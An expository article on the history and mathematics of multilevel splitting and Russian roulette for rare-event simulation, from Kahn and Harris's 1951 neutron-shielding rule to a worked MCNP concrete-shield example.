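# Origins of multilevel splitting in particle transport and telecommunications simulation

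## Why direct simulation fails on rare events and what splitting does about it

Multilevel splitting uses computer simulation to estimate the probability of an event so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never produce it. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) lists among its applications a neutron passing through a radiation shield, a data network losing traffic, and two aircraft colliding. The program simulates many random histories of the system, called trajectories, and replaces each one that gets part of the way to the event with several copies, which then evolve separately. It divides the original trajectory's weight, the number that determines how much it counts in the final estimate, among the copies. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951 for nuclear shielding. Engineers later applied it to telecommunications, and researchers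 now apply it to neural network failures.

### Direct simulation and its relative error

Monte Carlo estimation means running a random model many times and averaging the results. Direct simulation estimates the probability $p$ of an event by running the unchanged model $N$ times and dividing the number of runs in which the event occurs by $N$. Many papers call this crude Monte Carlo, and particle physicists call it analog simulation.

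Its error follows in a few lines. Score each run 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The mean score is $p$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean squared score is also $p$, so the variance of one score is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$, and the standard error of the estimate is the square root of the result. For a rare event the standard error alone is misleading. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and a million runs it comes to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which looks tiny and is some thirty times larger than $p$ itself. So the useful measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by $p$:

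$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives $(1-p)/p$ divided by the square of the relative error. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and a relative error of 10%, that is about $10^{11}$ runs, because that many runs produce the event about 100 times, and a random count of about 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%. At a thousand runs per second, this takes a little over three years. A 95% confidence interval that extends 10% to either side of the estimate requires nearly four times as many runs, according to a formula Tuffin gives in *Rare event simulation*.

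An event with probability $p = 10^{-9}$ occurs once in $10^9$ runs on average, so 999 in 1,000 experiments of a million runs will contain no occurrence. Each of these gives an estimate of zero with a confidence interval that, as Tuffin notes, runs from 0 to 0. In the remaining experiment the event usually occurs once, and the estimate is $10^{-6}$, a thousand times too high. Faster computers do not help for long, because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $1/p$. Wouters and Bouchet (2015), in *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis*, note that reliable statistics from a climate model on an event that recurs once in a century or a millennium would take at least hundreds of thousands of simulated years. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) starts from the same problem of infeasible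 sample sizes in statistical model checking, where analysts sample runs of a formally specified system to estimate the probability that it reaches some state.

### Breaking the event into stages

A rare event often lies at the end of a series of less rare ones. A queue cannot grow to 30 customers without first reaching 10 and then 20. Suppose the event of interest is that the queue reaches 30 before it next empties. Let $D_1$ be the event that it reaches 10 before emptying, $D_2$ that it reaches 20, and $D_3$ that it reaches 30. Whenever $D_3$ occurs, so do $D_2$ and $D_1$. The levels 10, 20 and 30 are thresholds. With $m$ of them, the probability of the last event is a product of conditional probabilities:

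$$p = P(D_1)\; P(D_2 \mid D_1)\; \cdots\; P(D_m \mid D_{m-1})$$

Here $P(D_2 \mid D_1)$ is the probability of reaching the second threshold among trajectories that have reached the first. The formula applies the definition of conditional probability $m-1$ times, so it is exact and does not require the stages to be independent.

Splitting needs fewer runs because each factor is much larger than the product. Nine factors of 1/10 make $10^{-9}$, and direct simulation estimates a probability of 1/10 to within 10% in 900 runs. If the stages are independent, their squared relative errors roughly add, so nine stages at 10% each give a product with a relative error of about 30%. Reducing that error to 10% takes 8,100 runs per stage, or about 73,000 in all, compared with $10^{11}$ for direct simulation.

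L'Ecuyer and colleagues make a similar calculation for $p = 10^{-20}$, with twenty stages of probability 1/10 and 1,000 runs at each. The relative error is about 0.4, compared with about 300 million for direct simulation with 1,000 runs. They call this setting oversimplified and offer it only for the order of magnitude, since the stage estimates generally depend on one another and placing the thresholds so evenly requires already knowing the probabilities.

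To estimate $P(D_2 \mid D_1)$, the program must start runs at the first threshold from the states in which trajectories actually arrive there, in the right proportions. In a network of several queues, one queue may reach 10 while its neighbours are empty or nearly full, and the chance of going on to 20 may be quite different in the two cases. Nobody knows the proportions in advance, but the trajectories that crossed the first threshold are a sample with the right proportions, so splitting copies those and continues from them.

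### A random walk by hand

A walk on the whole numbers starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, according to the toss of a fair coin. It stops when it reaches 0 or 8. What is the probability that it reaches 8?

This case is a good test because it has an exact answer. If $P_i$ is the probability of success from position $i$, then $P_i$ is the average of $P_{i+1}$ and $P_{i-1}$, because the next toss is equally likely to move the walk to either position. In *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, Sigman (2009) uses this relation to show that the probability increases by the same amount from each position to the next. The probabilities therefore lie on a straight line from $P_0 = 0$ to $P_8 = 1$, so $P_i = i/8$, and the probability from position 1 is 1/8. For a target of $b$, the probability from position $i$ is $i/b$.

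Now put thresholds at 2, 4 and 8. A walk at 1 reaches 2 before 0 with probability 1/2. A walk at 2 reaches 4 before 0 with probability 2/4, and a walk at 4 reaches 8 before 0 with probability 4/8. Every stage succeeds half the time. If the program replaces each walk that arrives at 2 or 4 by two copies, the doubling makes up on average for the half that fell to 0. Starting with 1,000 walks of weight 1, the expected numbers are these:

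| Stage | Walks at the start | Weight of each | Walks expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 500 |
| From 4 to 8 | 1,000 | 1/4 | 500 |

The 500 walks that arrive at 8 have a total weight of 125. Divided by the 1,000 walks at the start, that is 1/8.

In a real run, the counts vary by chance. For example, 512 walks might reach 2, so 1,024 copies start from there. If 497 of those reach 4, 994 copies continue, and 509 of them might reach 8. Their total weight is 509/4, and dividing by the number of initial walks gives an estimate of 0.127. The true probability is 0.125.

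A probability of 1/8 is large enough to estimate without splitting. Suppose instead that the target is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, with a threshold at every power of two on the way. There are now twenty stages, each still with a success probability of 1/2, and the program doubles the survivors at nineteen thresholds. The expected number of walks at the start of each stage is still 1,000. About 500 reach the target, each with weight $1/2^{19}$, and dividing their total weight by 1,000 gives $1/2^{20}$. If the program had run 1,000 walks directly, the chance of seeing at least one success would have been about one in a thousand. The number of copies has to match the success rate, though. With three copies at each threshold instead of two, the expected number of walks would grow more than two-thousandfold by the last stage.

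A variance formula in L'Ecuyer and colleagues gives splitting a squared relative error of $20/n$ for $n$ starting walks, so 2,000 walks are enough for a relative error of 10%. Direct simulation needs about 105 million walks for the same precision.

That comparison makes splitting look better than it is, because it counts walks and not steps. A fair walk between 0 and $b$ lasts $i(b-i)$ steps on average from position $i$, so the copies that start high up take many steps. For the fair walk, splitting is slower than direct simulation. It takes about $7 \times 10^{14}$ steps over all the stages to reach 10%, while direct simulation takes about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$.

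Splitting is worthwhile when the process drifts away from the rare event, as a stable queue does but a fair-coin walk does not. Consider a walk that starts at 1, aims for 20, and moves up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. Sigman's formula for unequal odds gives a success probability of $1/(2^{20}-1)$, almost exactly what it was before. Failed walks now end after about three steps on average, and copies made near the target also finish quickly. With a threshold at every whole number from 2 to 20 and two copies at each threshold below 20, splitting reaches 10% relative error in about half a million steps, compared with about 315 million for direct simulation.

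### Why copying does not change the average

When a trajectory of weight $w$ crosses a threshold, it has some probability $h$ of reaching the rare event from there. Without splitting, it adds $w$ to the final total with probability $h$ and nothing otherwise, which is $wh$ on average. If it is split into two copies of weight $w/2$, each starts from the same state and adds $wh/2$ on average, so together they still add $wh$. The same holds for any number of copies that share the weight equally, and at every later threshold. The splitting estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, even though the results of one stage affect the next.

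The splitting estimator is unbiased when averaged over all runs, including those in which no trajectory reaches the last threshold. Those runs have to count as estimates of zero. A user who discards and repeats them will overestimate the probability on average.

If both copies followed exactly the same path, they would succeed or fail together and the average would still be right, but the program would do twice the work without reducing the variance. A single trajectory's contribution has variance $w^2h(1-h)$, and two independent copies of half the weight have a combined variance of half that. Each copy therefore needs its own random numbers from the moment of splitting. This is easy to get wrong in a program that saves and restores the complete state of a simulation, because the saved state may include the state of the random number generator, and then every copy follows the same path.

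In a deterministic model, a copy of a trajectory would never diverge from its parent. Wouters and Bouchet faced this problem with the Lorenz '96 model, a simplified, chaotic model of the atmosphere. They add a very small disturbance, either to the copy's starting state or to the dynamics throughout, and the chaos then makes the trajectories diverge. The disturbance must be too small to distort the probability being estimated, so they advise repeating the calculation with progressively weaker noise and checking that the estimate stays the same.

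Trajectories split from the same ancestor share its history, even though each continues with fresh random numbers. This does no harm in the walk, because every walk that reaches 4 has the same prospects from there. In a network of queues, a few unusually favourable arrivals at an early threshold can become the ancestors of most of the trajectories that reach the last one. A thousand successes descended from three ancestors are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent successes.

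### How importance sampling differs

Importance sampling, the main alternative, makes the rare event common by changing the model's probabilities and then correcting with weights. In the fair walk to 8, a programmer could bias the coin towards upward steps and multiply the walk's weight, at each step, by the true probability of that step divided by the probability used. If the walk goes up from position $i$ with probability $(i+1)/(2i)$, every walk reaches 8 with a weight of exactly 1/8, so one walk gives the answer with no error. But this bias is derived from the formula $i/8$, which already contains the answer, and Wouters and Bouchet show that the ideal change of probabilities has this defect in general. A good approximation can still help greatly. In their example of a normally distributed quantity exceeding its mean by five standard deviations, shifting the distribution cuts the computing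 effort by a factor of 600,000. A poor choice can do worse than direct simulation, as Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) warn in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that even the customary theory-based designs can fail when an event has two or more equally likely ways of happening. Splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, calls importance sampling "intrusive" by contrast, and the difference matters to anyone with a large existing simulator, who may be able to stop, copy and restart it but not to rewrite its dynamics. However, splitting requires the user to know how to measure progress towards the event, which Hartmann, Jöster and colleagues (2026), in *Importance sampling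 with unbounded random stopping times*, consider a disadvantage. Position measures progress in the walk, but a system with thousands of variables has no such obvious measure.

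## How splitting began with particles in shields, 1948 to 1957

Splitting came out of work on radiation shields. Nuclear reactors release neutrons, which harm living tissue, so shield designers need to know what fraction of them will cross a wall of a given material and thickness. The physicist Herman Kahn worked on this question at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. Between 1948 and 1957, he and his co-authors Theodore Harris and Irwin Mann described how to split a simulated particle, how to end one at random, and how to adjust the weights correctly in both cases.

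### Neutrons in a slab

A neutron that enters a slab flies straight until it hits an atom, which either absorbs it or scatters it in a new direction, usually with less energy. The neutron's history ends when an atom absorbs it or when it leaves the slab, either through the face it entered or on the far side. A program can simulate this history by using random numbers to draw the distance to the next collision, the kind of collision and, if the neutron scatters, its new direction and energy, then repeating these steps until the history ends.

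The chance that a neutron flies a distance $x$ without a collision is $e^{-x/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the mean free path, the average distance between collisions. A slab twenty mean free paths thick therefore lets about one neutron in 485 million through without a collision. Others get through after scattering, and no simple formula gives their number, because it depends on every change of direction and loss of energy along the way. Simulation can model these changes well, but in a direct simulation of such a slab, almost no neutrons get through to be counted.

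The first computer simulations of neutrons were of fission devices rather than shields. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote to Robert Richtmyer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, outlining how a computer could follow neutrons as they spread and multiply in a fission device. Eckhardt (1987) considers this outline the first formulation of a Monte Carlo computation for an electronic machine. According to Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, a team that included von Neumann, his wife Klara and Nick Metropolis ran such a program in April 1948 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Neutrons in a fission device produce more neutrons, so a simulation has many to count, but nearly all neutrons disappear in a thick shield, so few are left to count.

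In the same year, Kahn (1948) gave a preliminary account of sampling methods for shields in *Particle histories for plane slabs*. According to RAND's abstract, he sought a balance between running many simple histories and running fewer, more elaborate ones. This is evidence that he was already weighing computing effort against information, but the abstract does not mention splitting, so it is unclear whether he was yet copying particles.

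A later RAND paper, *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), suggests two ways to make each history more complicated and more informative. In the first, the program never lets an atom absorb the neutron. At each collision it multiplies the neutron's weight by the probability of survival and continues the history. Histories become longer and take more computing time, but the fall in variance usually far outweighs the extra time. In the second, the program calculates after each collision the probability that the neutron now flies straight out of the far side, and adds up these probabilities instead of counting the neutrons that emerge.

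Neither device does much to bring neutrons deep into the slab. A neutron near the entry face has a negligible chance of flying straight out of the far side, so recording that chance exactly adds little. Kahn and Mann make this point by comparing the shield with a scattering experiment designed to estimate how many particles enter a detector. In that experiment, many simulated particles reach places from which the detector is relatively easy to hit, so recording probabilities improves the estimate enormously. In the shield, many particles reach such places only if the calculator also uses importance sampling or splitting.

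### The rule of 1951

RAND and the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, sponsored a symposium on Monte Carlo in Los Angeles from 29 June to 1 July 1949. Householder, Forsythe and Germond edited the proceedings, *Monte Carlo method* (1951), which include a paper by Kahn and Harris on pages 27 to 30. Kahn also wrote a separate 18-leaf RAND paper, *Modification of the Monte Carlo method*, dated November 1949.

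The rule for splitting is on page 28 of the proceedings, and Glasserman and colleagues quote it in full. When a particle passes from a less important region to a more important one, the program splits it in two. Each has half the weight of the original, and the program treats them independently from then on.

The rule is easiest to follow in a slab where all the neutrons enter at right angles to the face and every collision absorbs the neutron. Half of them survive a layer 0.69 mean free paths thick, since $e^{-0.69}$ is about 1/2. Twenty-nine such layers make a slab of about twenty mean free paths. If a direct simulation starts with 1,000 neutrons, on average about one will be left after ten layers, and almost certainly none after twenty. If the program instead splits each neutron into two of half the weight at each boundary between layers, about 1,000 enter every layer. Those in the eleventh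 have a weight of 1/1,024 each, and the 500 or so that leave the last layer have a weight of $1/2^{28}$ each. Their total weight divided by 1,000 is $1/2^{29}$, or about one in 537 million, which is the correct fraction for this slab.

Each of the two copies made at a boundary needs its own random numbers, so each draws a new distance to its next collision. This is valid because the exponential distribution of these distances is memoryless. If a neutron has already flown some way without a collision, its remaining distance to the next one has the same distribution as for a neutron starting from that point in the same direction.

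Unlike a neutron in the absorbing slab, a scattered neutron can cross a boundary going inwards, turn back, and cross inwards again, so the program needs a rule for whether to split it a second time. Glasserman and colleagues report that Kahn and Harris mention both splitting at every inward crossing and splitting only at the first. The 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues uses only the first crossing, while RESTART, the procedure published for telecommunications in 1991, splits at every upward crossing.

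Both versions have drawbacks. To split only at the first crossing, the program must record the deepest layer that each neutron or its ancestors have reached. A neutron that went ten boundaries deep and then returned to the entry layer still has a weight of 1/1,024, and following it there takes as much computing as following a fresh neutron of weight 1. Splitting at every crossing needs no such record, but a neutron that goes back and forth over one boundary gets lighter and more numerous each time. After three inward crossings there may be eight copies, each with an eighth of the original weight and none deeper than the original was at its first crossing. The program therefore needs a way to reduce the number of copies when they turn back.

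Kahn and Harris also noticed that splitting resembles a branching process, the mathematical model of a population in which each individual leaves a random number of children. In splitting, the parents are the neutrons entering one layer, and the children are their copies that enter the next. According to Glasserman and colleagues, Kahn and Harris did not pursue the connection. Harris was well placed to do so. *A conversation with Ted Harris* (Alexander, 1996) records that he joined RAND's mathematics department in 1947, the year he received his doctorate from Princeton, and stayed until 1966, later as its head. In 1963 he published a book on branching processes, which Glasserman and colleagues cite for the variance formula in their own analysis of splitting.

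### Russian roulette and the expected weight

Russian roulette reduces the number of light or unpromising particles when there are too many. The program ends each such particle with some fixed probability and increases the weight of those that survive to compensate. Kahn and Mann explain that the name comes from the game played with a revolver. In their account, roulette in effect merges the particles in an uninteresting region into fewer, heavier ones.

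The earlier argument that copying leaves the average unchanged extends to roulette. Let $x$ stand for the particle's position, direction and energy, and let $h(x)$ be the amount that a particle of weight 1 in that state adds to the final total on average, so that a particle of weight $w$ adds $w\,h(x)$. Now let the program replace it by $K$ particles in the same state, each of weight $W$, where $K$ and $W$ may be random but do not depend on anything that happens later. Together the new particles add

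$$E[KW]\;h(x)$$

on average, where $E$ denotes the expected value. This equals $w\,h(x)$ whenever $E[KW] = w$.

With splitting, $K$ is always $n$ and $W$ is always $w/n$, so their product is exactly $w$. With Russian roulette, the particle survives with probability $q$ and then has weight $w/q$, and otherwise nothing is left. The expected weight is

$$q \cdot \frac{w}{q} + (1-q)\cdot 0 = w.$$

A history may contain many such replacements. After the last one, the particles run on with no further replacements, so the argument applies directly and that replacement can be removed without changing the average. The one before it is now the last and can be removed for the same reason. Repeating this back to the start of the history leaves the direct simulation, which has the right average.

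The proof holds whichever regions the user considers important. If the user misjudges them, the program will split neutrons that are unlikely to contribute to the estimate and end some that were likely to. The estimate will then vary more from run to run, but its average will still be correct. The proof requires that the decision to split or to play roulette use only the particle's past and present. Both versions of the 1951 rule satisfy this, since whether a crossing is the first can be determined when it happens.

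Splitting keeps the total weight exactly constant, whereas roulette keeps it constant only on average and so adds noise. With $q = 1/10$, nine particles in ten disappear on average, and each survivor has ten times its former weight. If a survivor crosses the shield, it makes a single large contribution to the total. Roulette is worth using only when the computing time it saves can improve the estimate by more than the added noise worsens it.

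Together, the two operations solve the problem of neutrons that move back and forth between layers. Suppose the program splits a neutron in two at every inward crossing and, at every outward crossing, ends it with probability 1/2 and doubles its weight if it survives. A neutron that starts with weight 1 in the first layer then has weight 1/2 whenever it is in the second, 1/4 in the third, and 1 again if it survives back to the first. Its weight depends only on its current layer, so the program does not have to record the neutron's past.

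### How many copies a region deserves

RAND issued Kahn's fullest account of these methods, *Applications of Monte Carlo*, in 1954, and he revised it in 1956. The revised report (Kahn, 1956) covers random variables, integrals, integral and matrix equations, and ordinary differential equations. He wrote it for mathematicians, physicists and engineers with only a slight background in probability, and the abstract includes a warning that it has a strong flavour of the "cookbook".

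A splitting method must specify how many copies to make of a particle, and two is unlikely to suit every region of every shield. The right number depends on how uncertain the particle's fate is and how much computation it takes to follow the particle to its end. A particle whose fate is nearly certain warrants little computation, even if it is almost sure to get through the shield.

A calculation with a single round of splitting makes this exact. Suppose that the first part of a history costs $C_0$ on average and delivers a particle of weight 1 to region $i$ with probability $a_i$. From there the program follows $n_i$ independent copies, each with weight $1/n_i$. Following one copy costs $c_i$ on average, and $v_i$ is the variance of the score that a single particle of full weight would produce from there. For simplicity, all particles that arrive in the same region have the same prospects.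 The variance and the expected cost of one complete history are then

$$\text{variance} = B + \sum_i \frac{a_i v_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{cost} = C_0 + \sum_i a_i n_i c_i,$$

where $B$ is the variance due to the first part, which no amount of copying afterwards can reduce. More copies lower the variance and raise the cost. The quantity to minimise is their product, the work-normalised variance, because halving it halves the computing time needed for a given precision. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

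$$n_i = \sqrt{\frac{C_0}{B}\cdot\frac{v_i}{c_i}}.$$

A region should get twice as many copies if the remaining variance there is four times as large, or if following a copy takes a quarter of the computing time. Copies are also more useful when the first part of the history takes a long time to compute, because they reuse that work. If $n_i$ is below 1, the region should use Russian roulette with a survival probability of roughly $n_i$. This value is approximate because the formula leaves out the noise that roulette adds.

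The same formula shows why a particle's weight should depend on where it is and not on how it got there. If a particle arrives with weight $w$ instead of 1, the variance of its later score is $w^2$ times as large. The square root in the formula turns this into a factor of $w$, so a particle twice as heavy should be split into twice as many copies. Each copy then has the same weight, whatever the weight of its parent. In a slab where a neutron's later score depends mainly on its depth, the program can therefore use one target weight per depth. After a collision, it compares the neutron's weight with the target, splits the neutron if it is too heavy, and plays roulette if it is too light.

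Nobody knows $v_i$ and $c_i$ before running the calculation. Glasserman and colleagues briefly review nuclear work of the 1980s in which researchers estimated the terms of the variance in pilot runs and then searched numerically for the best splitting factors. Kahn and his contemporaries had to rely more on judgement. Kahn and Mann say only that the related question of how far to distort the probabilities in importance sampling requires both judgement and calculation, and they decline to discuss it further.

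### Two dice

Kahn and Mann show how roulette works with a problem they admit is trivial, finding the probability of throwing a total of three with two dice. Two of the 36 combinations give three (a one then a two, or a two then a one), so the answer is 1/18.

They toss the dice one at a time and measure the work by the number of tosses. If the first die shows three or more, the total cannot be three, so the program can record a zero without a second toss. This happens two times in three, so an experiment takes 4/3 tosses on average instead of two, one third fewer, and the estimate does not change. This is Russian roulette with a survival probability of zero, which is safe here because the first toss has ruled out success. If particles still have some chance of success, ending all of them would make the estimate too low, so the program has to let some survive with a higher weight.

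Kahn and Mann use only roulette in this example, but the formula for $n_i$ also applies to the promising first tosses. After a one or a two, the second die succeeds with probability 1/6, so $v = 5/36$. The variance due to the first toss is $B = 1/162$, and each toss takes one unit of work. The formula gives $\sqrt{162 \times 5/36}$, or about 4.7, so the program should toss the second die five times whenever the first shows a one or a two, and count each success as one fifth. When the first die shows three or more, $v$ is zero and the formula gives no second toss, which matches Kahn and Mann's choice.

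They also solve the problem by importance sampling. They load both dice so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6. A total of three is then four times as likely, so each success counts 1/4. They then use dice that show only ones and twos, and each success counts 1/9. In their third technique, the use of expected values, they toss only the first die and record the probability that the second would complete the total, which is 1/6 after a one or a two and zero otherwise. The table gives the average number of tosses that each scheme needs for a relative error of 10%.

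| Scheme | Experiments | Tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Toss both dice every time | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Drop the second toss when the first rules out a three | 1,700 | 2,267 |
| The same, with five second tosses after a one or a two | 500 | 1,333 |
| Load both dice to show a one or a two twice as often | 350 | 700 |
| Use dice that show only ones and twos | 100 | 200 |
| Toss the first die and record the chance for the second | 200 | 200 |

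Splitting and roulette together save about 60% of the tosses, but loading the dice saves far more. If the loading of the second die can depend on the result of the first, the variance can be reduced to zero, so that a single experiment gives the exact answer. Working out that loading requires solving the whole problem first, as with the perfectly biased coin for the random walk.

### Where importance sampling is hard to arrange

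It is obvious how to make a total of three more likely with dice, and still fairly clear how to make a particle more likely to get through a shield. Kahn and Mann advise favouring collisions that send the particle forwards, collisions that cost it little energy, long jumps forwards and short jumps back, and survival over absorption. They stress how much freedom a Monte Carlo experimenter has to do this. Their example is a green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes, which the experimenter, unlike a farmer, can produce immediately as long as its probability is not zero.

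The freedom to change the distribution is less useful when nobody has written that distribution down. Often the person doing the calculation has only a complicated procedure for generating samples, and does not know which of its many random choices to bias, or by how much, to bring more samples into a given region. That person may still have a good idea of how important each region is. In that situation, Kahn and Mann write, splitting and roulette achieve the same thing "ad hoc". The program adjusts the number of samples after they enter a region, so the method requires only a judgement of how important the region is.

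This is still the main reason for choosing splitting. Its weights are also simple fractions that anyone can check, whereas in importance sampling an error in calculating the correcting weights makes the answer wrong on average. Judging the regions poorly in splitting reduces only precision, though the loss can be very large. If the user overlooks the route by which most neutrons get through, such as a narrow duct in the shield, roulette may end nearly all the neutrons heading for it, and most runs will then give an estimate that is too low.

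Kahn and Mann also point out that an importance sampling design that estimates penetration accurately will be very poor for estimating reflection, because it neglects the particles that turn back. Roulette near the entry face has the same effect. They say that running two separate calculations can be better than compromising on one, but that the choice of what to concentrate on comes early in a long computation and is easy to get wrong.

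Kahn and Mann's examples go beyond nuclear physics because the paper was a draft chapter for a planned book, *Military Planning in an Uncertain World*. One is the vulnerability of an airfield to missiles. Another is a queue, where someone studying long waits can simulate heavier traffic or slower service to produce more of them. Kahn and Mann present these as cases for importance sampling and add that most of them could also illustrate splitting. So in 1957 they came at least close to the idea of splitting a queue simulation, 34 years before RESTART was published.

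Kahn and Mann say they know of cases in which importance sampling, splitting with roulette, and expected values each cut the effective variance on its own by a factor of roughly 10,000 to a million. Most of these problems would otherwise have been too long or too expensive to attempt, and some became easy enough to work out by hand. All the large gains came from physics and engineering. In operations research, the mathematical study of military and industrial decisions, the factors were between 2 and 100. The paper does not describe the individual cases, so these figures are two experienced users' recollections rather than repeatable measurements. The difference between the fields is plausible, because a thick-shield problem has a very small answer and an obvious direction of progress, while a problem about a bombing campaign often has neither feature.

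The two of them write that the greatest gains often come from exploiting specific details of the problem. So if one cannot have both, it is better to have such calculations designed by a person mainly interested in the problem than by one mainly interested in statistics. For splitting, that means someone who knows which parts of the shield matter.

### Who had the idea

Kahn and Harris published the earliest description of splitting that later authors cite, in 1951. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, report that this paper attributes the idea to von Neumann. In a 1957 footnote, Kahn and Mann credited both the idea and the names "Russian roulette" and "splitting" to von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who worked at Los Alamos.

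Both statements credit von Neumann. They are not independent, since Kahn co-wrote both papers, but he had nothing to gain by crediting someone else. Von Neumann also had the opportunity, since he had worked out in 1947 how a computer should follow neutrons through matter, and Kahn and Mann say the idea first arose in connection with particle diffusion. Only the 1957 footnote credits Ulam. Kahn may have learned more by then, or he may have been crediting the pair known for Monte Carlo in general. Neither attribution comes with a date or a document, so it is impossible to say which of the two men thought of splitting first, or whether they thought of roulette at the same time.

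Kahn turned the idea into a working technique and explained it in print to people outside the weapons laboratories. Hodgson and colleagues write that others still rediscovered splitting independently many times after 1951. Their examples include RESTART, for studying lost data in telecommunications networks, and a method that Peter Grassberger published in 1997 for simulating long-chain polymer molecules.

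## Setting up a shielding calculation with splitting

By the late 1970s, a shield designer could use splitting without writing a program for it, because Los Alamos had built the method into MCNP, its general-purpose code for simulating neutrons and photons. The MCNP manual (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1979) puts splitting with Russian roulette first among the code's techniques for reducing variance. The designer still had to divide the shield into regions and judge how important each one was. Thomas Booth of Los Alamos explained how to do this in a series of talks in 1983, which he wrote up in *A Sample Problem for Variance Reduction in MCNP* (Booth, 1985). He takes a single shield, adds one technique at a time, and reports the failed runs as well as the successful ones.

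### Cells and importances

The user divides the shield into cells and gives each one a number, its importance. When a neutron crosses from cell $m$ into cell $n$, MCNP calculates the ratio of the two importances:

$$v = \frac{I_n}{I_m}$$

If $v$ is 1, the neutron continues unchanged. If $v$ is greater than 1, the program splits the neutron into $v$ copies and divides its weight by $v$. If $v$ is less than 1, the program plays Russian roulette with survival probability $v$. Importances that double from each cell to the next therefore give the two-for-one splitting and even-odds roulette described earlier. Multiplying every importance by ten would change nothing, because only their ratios matter.

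The ratio need not be a whole number. For $v$ between $n$ and $n+1$, the program makes $n$ copies with probability $n+1-v$ and $n+1$ copies with probability $v-n$, so the average number of copies is $v$. With $v = 2.15$, a neutron becomes two copies 85% of the time and three copies 15% of the time. MCNP gives every copy a weight of $w/2.15$, where $w$ is the neutron's weight before the crossing, so the total weight afterward is $0.93w$ or $1.40w$ and averages $w$. A program could instead preserve the total exactly by giving each copy $w/2$ when there are two and $w/3$ when there are three.

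MCNP's scheme adds this noise but keeps a neutron's weight dependent only on its current cell. If neutrons start with weight $w_s$ in a cell of importance $I_s$, and no other technique changes their weights, those in cell $j$ have weight $w_s I_s/I_j$. Booth reports from experience that large variations in weight make estimates worse. He had also shown mathematically that MCNP's scheme is the better of the two schemes when the variance is high.

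MCNP never splits a neutron entering a void. Nothing in a void can make the copies diverge, so they would all reach the far side together. The split should happen when the neutron next enters a cell containing material.

### 180 centimetres of concrete

Booth designed his test problem so that he could apply most of MCNP's techniques to it, and he warns that a real shield seldom needs so many. A source at one end of a concrete cylinder, 100 cm in radius, emits neutrons in all directions. Half have 14 MeV (million electronvolts), a quarter have 2 MeV, and the rest have energies in between. The neutrons must cross 180 cm of concrete, which he divided into eighteen 10 cm cells, numbered 2 to 19. Cell 20, beyond the concrete, is a void about 18 metres long, and cell 21 is a 10 cm layer of concrete at a hundredth of the normal density. A detector stands to one side, two metres from the axis. A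 neutron counts only if it collides in cell 21 and still has more than 0.01 MeV. The program removes any neutron that leaves through the side of the cylinder.

A direct simulation of 3,919 histories took 0.61 minutes. It recorded 2,176 entries into cell 3, 511 into cell 6 and 31 into cell 11, and no neutron got past cell 14. Many of the neutrons deep in the concrete had become too slow for the detector to register. Booth therefore told the program to stop tracking any neutron below 0.01 MeV, which allowed 13,968 histories in about the same time. Still no neutron reached the detector, and the deepest got only to cell 13.

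Such a cutoff is safe here because slow neutrons cannot contribute to the answer. In problems where they can, for example by causing fission or producing photons, the cutoff makes the answer too low, even though the reported error still shrinks towards zero as the run continues. Using Russian roulette on slow neutrons instead avoids this bias.

The failed run with the cutoff did show how to set the importances. The numbers of neutrons entering cells 3 to 7 were 4,445, 2,197, 973, 467 and 233, so each cell let through about half. Booth accordingly doubled the importance from each cell to the next, from 1 in cell 2 to 131,072 in cell 19. This time 2,118 histories, again in 0.60 minutes, sent 163 neutrons out of the far side of the concrete. Each had a weight of 1/131,072, so the estimated fraction that gets through is

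$$\frac{163}{131{,}072 \times 2{,}118} = 5.87 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in 1.7 million. If the 163 neutrons had been independent, the relative error would have been about 8%. MCNP reported 24%, which is what about 17 independent arrivals would give. Many of the 163 were copies of the same few ancestors.

### The figure of merit

To compare runs of different lengths, MCNP reports a figure of merit,

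$$\text{FOM} = \frac{1}{R^2\,T},$$

where $R$ is the relative error and $T$ is the computing time in minutes. It equals the square of the quantity estimated, divided by the work-normalised variance. Doubling the number of histories halves $R^2$ and doubles $T$, so the figure should stay roughly constant as a healthy run continues. A relative error of 10% takes $100/\text{FOM}$ minutes.

The run with splitting had a figure of merit of 27, so it would reach a relative error of 10% in a little under four minutes. Direct simulation with the energy cutoff would need about 170 million histories to reach the same error, or roughly five days at the speed of Booth's run. The table shows his first six runs, with results for neutrons leaving the concrete.

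| Techniques in use | Histories | Minutes | Estimated fraction | Relative error | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct simulation) | 3,919 | 0.61 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Energy cutoff | 13,968 | 0.60 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cutoff, importance ratio 2 | 2,118 | 0.60 | $5.87 \times 10^{-7}$ | 24% | 27 |
| Cutoff, ratio 2.15 from cell 9 onwards | 1,520 | 0.58 | $5.03 \times 10^{-7}$ | 27% | 23 |
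| The same, with roulette on energy | 4,699 | 0.61 | $8.38 \times 10^{-7}$ | 18% | 50 |
| The same, with absorption by weight | 2,099 | 0.61 | $5.62 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% | 37 |

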